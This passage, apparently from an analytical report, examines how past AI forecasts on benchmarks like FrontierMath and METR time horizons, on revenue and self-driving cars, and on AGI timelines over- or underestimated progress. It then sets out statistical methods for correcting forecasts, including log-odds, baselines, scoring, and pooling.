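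Young people's position in the labour market may explain the rise in pessimism better than familiarity with AI does, since they were already its heaviest users. They are the ones looking for first jobs, and Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported a poll in which about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. They may be wrong about the cause, since employers dismiss people for many reasons.

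Nearly all of these polls are American, and opinion elsewhere has moved differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

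## Why expectations run ahead on some targets and behind on others

People have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives one prediction from each kind of forecaster, from the 1950s to 2025.

| Forecasters | Target | How far ahead | Direction | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 10 years | Ahead | 30 years |
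| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 30 years | Behind | 28 years |
| Hypermind's forecasters, 2021 | Best MATH score | 10 months | Behind | 38 points |
| Expert panel, mid-2025 | FrontierMath score of 75% | 5½ years | Behind | More than 4 years |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The scenario's measurable events | 16 months | Ahead | Events moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |
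| Musk, December 2015 | Cars that drive themselves completely | 2 years | Ahead | At least 9 years |
| Economists, 2025 | Time that AI saves experienced programmers | None (tools already in use) | Ahead | 58 points |
| American public, 2018 | Even chance of human-level machines | 8 years | Ahead, so far | Unknown until such machines exist |

One row of the table can't represent a whole body of predictions. Alexander thought researchers' 2016 milestone forecasts were about right, and the AI Digest group's forecasts ran behind on revenue and ahead on public concern in the same survey. But the three forecasts in the table that ran behind all concern mathematics and date from 2021 or later. How far ahead people were looking doesn't separate these three from the rest, since forecasters missed badly at both ten months and thirty years.

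### Straight lines and log-odds

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later, a gain of 38.7 points. The simplest way to forecast the best score for September 2026 from there is to assume the same gain every month. Nine more months would add 29 points, which gives about 70%. The actual score was 94%.

Equal gains in points are seldom equally hard, and a straight line eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid both problems by converting the score *p* to *log-odds*:

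L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. On this scale, going from 10% to 20% is as big a step as going from 80% to 90%. The log-odds of the FrontierMath score rose from −3.89 to −0.38 in a year, a gain of 3.52. Adding three-quarters of that gain, or 2.64, would bring the log-odds to 2.26, which is a score of about 91%.

Todd blames a similar mistake for some of his own low forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. He was describing an ordinary logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the score by the same amount. That works for low scores, but here it would forecast 390% for September 2026. A log-odds scale behaves almost the same way at the low end, and its forecasts never go above 100%.

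The starting score matters as much as the scale. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, and a forecaster who started from that figure would have seen much slower progress during 2025:

| Score assumed for the end of 2024 | Straight-line forecast for September 2026 | Log-odds forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 10% | 64% | 73% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% |

The choice of scale hardly matters if the starting score was 24%, but that figure is in doubt. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the model scored lower when Epoch AI tested it the following April.

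The scores aren't strictly comparable either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the 2% came from preliminary runs with different software. OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, possibly with more computing power, and possibly on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used later. In November 2025, shortly before the year-end score, Epoch AI also began letting models process ten times as much text on each problem.

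The biggest change came in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the main set of 300. Scores rose "across the board", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The 94% score came after this change, so it is presumably for the corrected version.

A rough calculation shows how much the correction could matter. If models got no credit for faulty problems, a score of 40.7% on the old test would be 71% on the sound problems, and 2% would be 3.5%. The log-odds line then gives 98% for September 2026, and the straight line gives an impossible 122%. If the log-odds line starts from o3's 24% instead, which becomes 42%, it gives 86%. These are extreme cases, because models did sometimes get credit for faulty problems, but they still suggest that the close match between 91% and 94% was partly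 luck. Log-odds are the better scale for this benchmark, but the example can't show how accurate they are.

The scale also can't fully explain the expert panel's error. The panel forecast a rise from 19% to 75% by the end of 2030, a gain of about 0.46 a year in log-odds. Even measured from o3's disputed 24%, the score gained 0.78 during 2025. The experts therefore expected slower progress than occurred on either scale. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Epoch AI found from the written reasons in the AI Digest survey that many people assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Multiplying is the right way to extend a growing quantity with no ceiling, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Todd's other explanation fits better here. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one.

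The same confusion about scales can make people too optimistic when a task needs near-perfect reliability. A car that handles 90% of trips without help looks almost finished. In log-odds, it is less than a quarter of the way from 50% to 99.99%, because each extra nine adds about 2.3. Nobody has shown that self-driving cars improve in a straight line on this scale, but this confusion may help explain why Musk was wrong by nine years even though he was seeing real progress.

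### Slow diffusion and fast revenue

The best-known case that AI's effects will arrive slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities improve quickly. Developers first have to turn a new method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work to benefit much from it.

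Unreliability slows the adoption of AI because a system that usually works is of little use where mistakes are serious. Some failures also appear only in real use. In medicine and transport, regulators want evidence of safety, which takes time to collect. Habits change slowly even where no rule prevents it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and trained workers to use the new layout.

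Requiring high reliability can greatly shorten the tasks an AI system can handle. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Under this model, the tasks a system completes 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, so a 50% time horizon of 40 hours shrinks to 35 minutes at 99%. The model may not hold for the newest systems, but if it is roughly right, a company that needs 99% reliability has far less to gain from them than the 40-hour figure suggests.

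Diffusion explains why radiologists still have jobs after AI learned to read many scans, and why better models haven't had large effects on employment. It explains less about drivers, because Tesla's cars couldn't do the job by the promised dates, regardless of what regulators allowed. It also can't explain why economists were wrong about programmers, who already had the AI tools and still worked more slowly with them.

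AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence against slow diffusion. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which forecast faster progress than occurred on most targets, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. Use at work is also spreading faster than expected. Most of the panel forecast that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

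Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who had adopted personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't find such comparisons convincing. Trying a chatbot costs little or nothing, whereas a computer was a major purchase, and even people who use a chatbot only occasionally count as users.

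Their objection is weaker against revenue, because customers who pay billions are using the product for something. But revenue can grow very fast while the economy hardly changes. If all of that $100 billion had come from American customers, it would be about 0.3% of American output. Enthusiastic customers in a few industries can produce that much revenue, but raising national productivity requires change in hospitals, shops, schools and building sites. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about output and employment, though they would need to explain revenue growth like this if it continued for a few more years.

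### Incentives, attention and the hype cycle

Researchers in the *sociology of expectations* study how predictions affect what people do, as well as whether they come true. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Mads Borup and colleagues, 2006) sets out the approach. A promise about a new technology attracts money and recruits, and once competitors start to act on it, staying out looks risky. The promise then becomes a target that engineers have to meet. The usual example is Moore's law, the 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies later planned their products around it, which helped to keep it true.

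AI forecasts may also be self-fulfilling. Investors who believe them pay for data centres, and more computing power makes better models. AI infrastructure accounted for about 0.8% of American output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Optimistic forecasts could come true on benchmarks because computing power helps a great deal there, but computing power has much less effect on how quickly a hospital changes its procedures.

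The consultancy Gartner popularised a simpler account in 1995. In its *hype cycle*, a breakthrough attracts publicity and expectations rise to a peak. They then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint, and recover gradually as people learn what the technology is good for.

Most technologies don't follow this path. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that, of more than 200 technologies, only a handful moved through the stages in anything like the expected order. Over 50 appeared in only one year's chart. *The Economist* estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that reach the trough never recover.

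Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. AI companies' revenue and mathematical results then improved faster than almost anyone had forecast. This doesn't strictly refute Gartner, because its curve describes expectations, not capability. But an investor or official who took the trough as a sign of slowing progress would have been badly misled.

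Incentives can make a prediction bolder, but they don't explain most of the errors. Musk had something to sell and ran ahead, and Simon and Newell had a young field to promote. The economists who forecast the programming trial were wrong too, even though they had nothing to sell and could earn money by being accurate. The public also had no stake in its early dates. The company heads who stood to gain most from optimism have recently been closer to the truth than independent experts, so knowing a forecaster's incentives doesn't tell us how fast the technology is moving.

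### Researchers inside and outside the leading companies

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research, and whether that would lead to AI improving itself faster and faster. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

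Both groups expected AI to become good at coding first and at research later. Most people at the leading companies thought steady improvement would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several thought AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. A professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

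The participants gave several reasons for the divide. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics remembered decades of broken promises and worked in a culture that rewards criticism, which gave them an incentive to be cautious. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject of self-improving AI risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

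In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers closest to the work knew its weaknesses and were less certain than the officials who relied on it. In the AI interviews, by contrast, the people closest to the work were more confident. This could be because they had seen good evidence, or because the doubters had already left or never joined.

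Events since then have mostly favoured the company researchers, though few of them gave dates. One guessed that AI needed about five more doublings to reach a 40-hour time horizon. At the seven-month doubling time that Margondai and colleagues give for the years since 2019, that would take almost three years, but AI reached it in about 14 months. The researcher had good reason to expect a 40-hour horizon, but anyone using the published trend to date it would have predicted it much too late.

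The study is too small to show how common these views are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories. The expert panel, more than ten times as large, found little difference between computer scientists and people from industry, but its questions were mostly about near-term measurements. Researchers may agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up, since published results provide much less evidence about that.

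### Changing definitions of success

Some disputes about the record of AI forecasts arise because people change what they count as success. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess without the general intelligence that many early researchers had expected of a great chess program. Observers can then treat a correct prediction as a failure because the achievement seems to mean less than the forecaster expected.

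The standard for judging AI at mathematics has changed several times in two years, and the same model can do very well on one test and poorly on another. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested the same model on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved two (3%), and four other AI systems solved none.

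The second test is hard partly because Adamczewski and Bloom used only problems that were still open in August 2026, which excluded any that AI had already solved, and Bloom picked them for their difficulty. Each system also had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. A score of 3% is therefore consistent with the earlier successes. A year earlier, even one such solution would have surprised most of the expert panel.

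The way a test is set up can change the standard just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different connection to the model, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. OpenAI's announcement used the higher figure. A forecast of 80% would have been about 17 points too high or 20 points too low, depending on which result the question's organisers accepted.

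Changing standards help explain why people disagree about whether the same events show that AI was overhyped. They don't explain the errors on mathematics benchmarks in the table, because the forecasters knew which test they were forecasting. Later corrections to FrontierMath account for only part of the gap.

### Overhyped, underestimated or both

People who think AI is overhyped can point to the promises that affected the most people. Commuters still drive themselves despite Musk's 2015 prediction about self-driving cars, and any medical student who avoided radiology because of Hinton's forecast gave up a well-paid career. Experts expected AI to save programmers more than a third of their time when it was slowing them down. Robots, promised in science fiction decades ago, succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 figure that Margondai and colleagues cite from Stanford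 HAI.

Benchmarks can also overstate AI's abilities. Models may have seen the answers in training, companies often grade their own products, and a test may not measure the skill it's named after. On AI's discoveries, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. Without knowing how many problems a system attempted, readers can't work out how often it succeeds. But this argument is about AI's usual performance, so it doesn't make AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem less surprising to people who had expected nothing like it for decades.

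Todd gave the opposite verdict in October 2026. Looking back over 18 months, he concluded that almost everyone except company leaders had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. He included himself. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI passed before the end of 2025. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

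His conclusion is right for mathematics, coding and revenue in that period. It is less certain as a general rule, because progress in those months was unusually fast and many of the misses share a cause. Of his own forecasts that he scored, three fell within his stated range and two were far too slow. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He was right not to expect large effects on employment or output yet.

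The view that people overestimate some targets and underestimate others fits more of the evidence. Open Philanthropy found this pattern before the current boom, in a Metaculus forecasting tournament that paid for accuracy. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. The AI Digest survey later found the same split between benchmarks and public concern, in a group with very different views.

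Expectations have recently been too low where one good model is enough to set a record or win over a few large customers, and too high where a system must almost never fail or millions of people have to change what they do. This isn't simply a split between what AI can do and its effects on society, because revenue is one of those effects and expectations for it were too low. The pattern is based on a small number of cases and has exceptions. For example, forecasters were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, although a single model could have set the record there too.

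Progress on a target can also move from behind a forecast to ahead of it. The *AI 2027* team estimated that AI's effect on the speed of AI research went from well below the team's forecast to above it within nine months.

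## How to correct a forecast by its track record

Errors in AI forecasts vary with what is being forecast and can change direction within a year, so no single correction works for all of them. But a reader can usually improve on a published forecast by making the claim precise, comparing it with a simple baseline, adjusting for the forecaster's track record, and combining the result with other forecasts.

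The available track records are short. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main AGI forecasting methods, including expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, trend extrapolation and scenarios. They found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate these methods. Any correction is therefore rough, and much of its value is in showing which assumptions change the answer.

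### Make the claim checkable

A vague claim such as "AI agents will soon handle long software projects" can be checked only if it has a target, a date and a source that will settle it. For example, it could become "METR will publish a 50% time horizon above 160 hours for some AI system by 31 December 2027." The forecast should also cover how it will be settled if METR changes its test or stops publishing, the kind of problem AI Digest had with OpenAI's risk ratings.

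The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has good rules for its predictions. Each one names an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away, and its wording doesn't change after publication.

Benchmark forecasts need more detail because a score depends not only on the model but also on the version of the benchmark, the instructions and software around the model, the computing budget, the grader, and the date (Costa, 2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*). GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart, so a forecast that doesn't specify the software could be right by one score and wrong by the other.

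### Allow for changes in the test

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones using public evidence up to 12 August 2026, but found that the evidence couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He instead published an audit of the evidence, covering 62 AI systems.

One common method predicts what AI will be able to do from the computing power (compute) used to train it. A forecaster needs measures of both for the same systems, but Costa had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for only seven. He had no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the model private), including every one from 2026, and METR had not measured any of the 35 open ones. A trend fitted to seven systems can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods or data.

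Changing a test can also change how fast progress appears. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. Costa found that each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so the same progress looks faster on the new version. A horizon that doubles every 5.5 months on the old version doubles every 4.6 months on the new one.

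The April 2026 revision of AI 2027's forecast cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. By Costa's central figure, the new test accounts for most of the cut, though his interval runs from almost none of it to all of it. The new estimate may well be better, but to the extent that the cut comes from the new test, it corrects an old measurement and is not evidence that AI was speeding up.

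Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores on the two tests moved almost one for one when measured in log-odds, with a slope of 0.98, compared with 1.31 in percentages. Six systems are too few for a firm conclusion. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems with both scores.

METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect nearly three-quarters of the evidence. METR's share would probably be lower in a wider collection, because Costa chose systems partly for the forecast he planned to make. Still, forecasts that all start from METR's chart provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

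### Compare with simple baselines

A forecaster adds information only by doing better than a method that needs no expertise. The two simplest such methods assume either that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The comparison below includes both methods and Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. By November it was roughly 40 hours.

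| Method | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Doublings short of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 hours | 3.1 |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every 7 months) | 15 hours | 1.4 |
| Recent trend (doubling every 5.5 months) | 21 hours | 1.0 |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours | 0.7 |

A forecaster's skill relative to a baseline is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

Cotra's error was about three-quarters smaller than the error from assuming no change, but only about a quarter smaller than the error from extending the recent trend. Anyone could therefore have achieved most of her accuracy by extending the trend in METR's chart. Her result still compares well with the 2022 tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat either kind of baseline.

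Extending a trend requires an assumption about its shape. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that time horizons might be following an S-curve and not an exponential. They took METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where *h* is the horizon, *d* is the model's release date, γ is a ceiling, and the other two parameters set the timing and steepness. The curve starts out almost exponential, rises fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off. Their best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

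Those two errors can't be compared fairly. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise the same error they report. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a model with a one-minute horizon as much weight as one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different errors and that they tested the S-curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

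Later measurements provide a better check on the curve. A curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. The low end of METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, which is already above the ceiling, and November's 40-hour figure is far above it. The change of test doesn't account for the difference. If the two versions agree at one hour, Costa's slope converts 40 hours on the new test to about 21 on the old one, which is still well above the ceiling.

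Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible model, in which a system's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Under this model, growth should be slowing by now unless there has been a new breakthrough. The pace reported in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, shows no sign of slowing. But no measurement will count as evidence against the model if its defenders can add another S-curve whenever progress continues.

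They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they have a point, though they didn't claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. Before an S-curve bends, it is nearly identical to an exponential, so a good fit to past data is little help in predicting when growth will slow. It seems reasonable to extend the exponential for a doubling or two and to allow for a growing chance of a slowdown after that.

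### Score the forecaster

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for each verdict. Half credit matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate for that batch is 20% without half credit and 45% with it.

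A hit rate depends heavily on which questions the forecaster picks. Suppose Dora predicts ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and nine happen. Emil predicts ten that each have a 20% chance, and four happen. Dora's hit rate is more than twice Emil's, but she got only the expected number right, while Emil got twice the expected number.

The State of AI Report says it mostly predicts unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well. Indeed, someone who had bet against all 69 predictions would have won 36 times (52%), counting partial hits as failures. But if the typical event had a 20% chance, luck would have produced about 14 hits, and the report had 33. Nobody recorded the events' chances beforehand, so we can't calculate how much skill the record shows. The predictions also came without probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score or check calibration.

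The 48% isn't comparable with other hit rates, because some sets of forecasts are easier than others. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* grades forecasts from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and finds that 41% of 5,807 came true. One success that the site displays is a comment of 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later. A forecast like that is much easier than one about the following year.

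Ranking people by how sure we can be of their hit rate doesn't solve this problem. The Prediction Archive, a database of tens of thousands of predictions, uses the Wilson score, which rewards both the number of predictions and their accuracy. The economist Alex Tabarrok was surprised to rank first. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *The Prediction Archive* that his fellow economist Bryan Caplan had been more accurate but had made fewer predictions. Tabarrok also noticed that the AI that collects the predictions sometimes includes remarks about current events. For the State of AI Report, the same method gives a 95% interval of 36% to 59% for the underlying hit rate, but it doesn't account for how hard the questions were.

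Breaking a record down by subject is more useful. In July 2026 the State of AI Report's authors did this for their predictions from 2018 to 2024, giving half credit for partial hits:

| Subject | Graded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (products, adoption, company behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

A reader could reasonably trust the authors more on what AI companies will build than on which companies will buy others. But their 38% score on investment rests on only four predictions, so a sensible estimate of their accuracy there lies between 38% and the 59% they scored overall at that point, probably closer to 59%.

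Several of their missed predictions came true after the deadline. One from 2018 said that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The forecasters rightly graded it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A simple count of hits and misses loses this information, so it's worth recording how late each event was.

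Scoring forecasts before their deadlines biases the results. The expert panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 is already known to be too low, because the score passed it in 2026. If another of the panel's 2030 forecasts is too high, nobody can be certain of that until 2030. Any current list of long-range errors will therefore contain too many underestimates. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had happened early, with their scheduled date still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points.

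Scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed corrects this bias. Even on those questions, forecasters underestimated progress on MATH in 2022 and Cybench in 2025, so the bias doesn't explain these benchmark errors.

### Stretch the date, widen the range and pool

Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of the top AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the large survey of researchers is 2047. Suppose the head of an AI company says in December 2026 that AGI is two years away.

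Start by stretching the date. Todd found that events company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. The middle of that range, in multiples, is the square root of three, about 1.7. Two years then becomes about three and a half, which is mid-2030. (Dividing the two years by the pace multiplier from the AI 2027 grading would be the same kind of correction.)

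Then widen the range. Todd's figures come from short forecasts about software during a period of fast progress, and Musk's self-driving cars have taken at least 5.5 times as long as he said. An 80% range of one to 12 years seems reasonable. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is

P(t) = Φ(ln(t / 3.46) / 0.98)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, 3.46 is the stretched wait in years, and 0.98 produces the chosen range.

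Finally, average these probabilities with the researchers' own. The researchers' figure for 2028 is an interpolation.

| By the end of | Company head, corrected | Survey of researchers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 29% | about 12% | 21% |
| 2031 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| 2047 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

The average reaches 50% at about the end of 2033. That date depends mostly on weighting the two sources equally. Giving the company head three-quarters of the weight moves it to 2031, and giving the researchers three-quarters moves it to about 2040. The date also depends on what is being forecast, because HLMI includes physical work and a company head's AGI usually doesn't. Replacing the survey with the expert panel's AGI forecast gives about 2036.

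Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, so track records can't settle how much weight to give each forecaster. Company leaders have predicted AI progress better than researchers over the past 18 months or so, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views in its 2022 tournament.

Because forecasts depend so much on judgement, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use them to lay out scenarios rather than to plan around a single date. They also suggest choosing in advance which events would force a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help. If the 40-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks around March 2027, though METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects.

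### Misses that share a cause

Many forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low, so a reader may want to raise all new ones. The record supports this more strongly if more of the misses were independent. Ten independent forecasts by someone without bias would all be too low only about once in a thousand times. But if one new training method raised all ten scores, ten low forecasts are about as much evidence of bias as one.

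Most cases lie somewhere between these two. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors, then *n* forecasts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8. The correlation is probably high for forecasts about 2025, because developers had recently begun training models to reason step by step, which helped in mathematics and programming at the same time.

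The same caution applies to agreement between methods, which strengthens a forecast only to some extent when the forecasters share information. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they argue that agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. But the people behind those forecasts were watching the same new models, and many were reading the same METR chart.

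Correcting for past underestimates can overshoot. Forecasters read about their mistakes and raise their next forecasts, so a reader who raises them again corrects the same mistake twice. Cotra's March 2026 revision of her time-horizon forecast probably overshot. The faster progress that caused the earlier misses might also have been a one-off.

A partial correction is safer than a full one. Suppose a group's past forecasts were too low by a factor of two, and the record amounts to about two independent forecasts. A half correction would multiply the next forecast by about 1.4 (the square root of 2) instead of 2. Using half is a judgement. The correction should be closer to full with more independent misses, and closer to none if the forecaster has already adjusted for past errors.

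### Pool forecasts from different sources

In October 2026 the journal *PNAS* published a large test of how accurate pooled forecasts are. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting website Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, and were made from hours to years ahead. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time.

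NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) ("Israeli scientists tried to answer the question") also reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because people got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. But the platforms' probabilities were too high for events in technology, international relations and military conflict, and too low for events in elections.

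For technology in general, a reader should lower the market's probability, but for AI benchmarks the record suggests expecting more progress than forecasters do. Both findings can be right. Many questions about technology ask whether a company will launch a product or finish a deal by some date, and companies are often late, but only one developer has to succeed for the best score on a test to rise. A correction should come from forecasts on similar questions, even if there are only twenty of those and a million on other subjects.

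The preprint *The knowability of the future* suggests that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published version's abstract claims only that the platforms give informative estimates of how likely events are. This milder claim is easier to defend, because calibration is only one of the two qualities a good forecast needs.

Some statisticians move an average forecast away from 50%, because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and the average therefore tends to be too cautious. If several people with different evidence average 70%, doubling the log-odds gives 84%. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that this can make the forecast worse when the forecasters share a bias. About a year before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, the expert panel's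 median chance of that happening by 2030 was 20%. Doubling the log-odds would have lowered it to 6%.

### Consult AI forecasters

AI systems can now forecast too, at low cost and on almost any question. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. It based this on ForecastBench, which takes some questions from public data, such as economic statistics and share prices, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

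The statistical test behind the announcement checks whether the data rule out equal accuracy. They didn't for Cassi AI (p = 0.41) or for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16), but that doesn't prove the accuracy is equal. The institute also had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions, because it had last collected their answers in 2024. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

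Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, also objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the market questions could be answered from sports or climate records, and that an AI system might score well by copying market prices. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been given. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

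Averaging a prediction market's forecast with a less accurate AI forecast can beat the market alone if their errors differ enough. Suppose the market's average squared error is 1.0 and the AI's is 1.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average of the two forecasts has a squared error of 0.93, better than either. If the AI mostly copies the market and the correlation is 0.99, the squared error is 1.09, worse than the market alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its AI system did worse than the market consensus on questions from busy prediction markets, but that combining the two beat the consensus.

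Metaculus reports that in its spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, a lead small enough to be chance (p = 0.247). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville, who has worked with one of the competing companies, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on 20 August. He cautions that the event is more like an exhibition than a strict test. People and AI systems can choose how many questions to answer, which affects their ranking.

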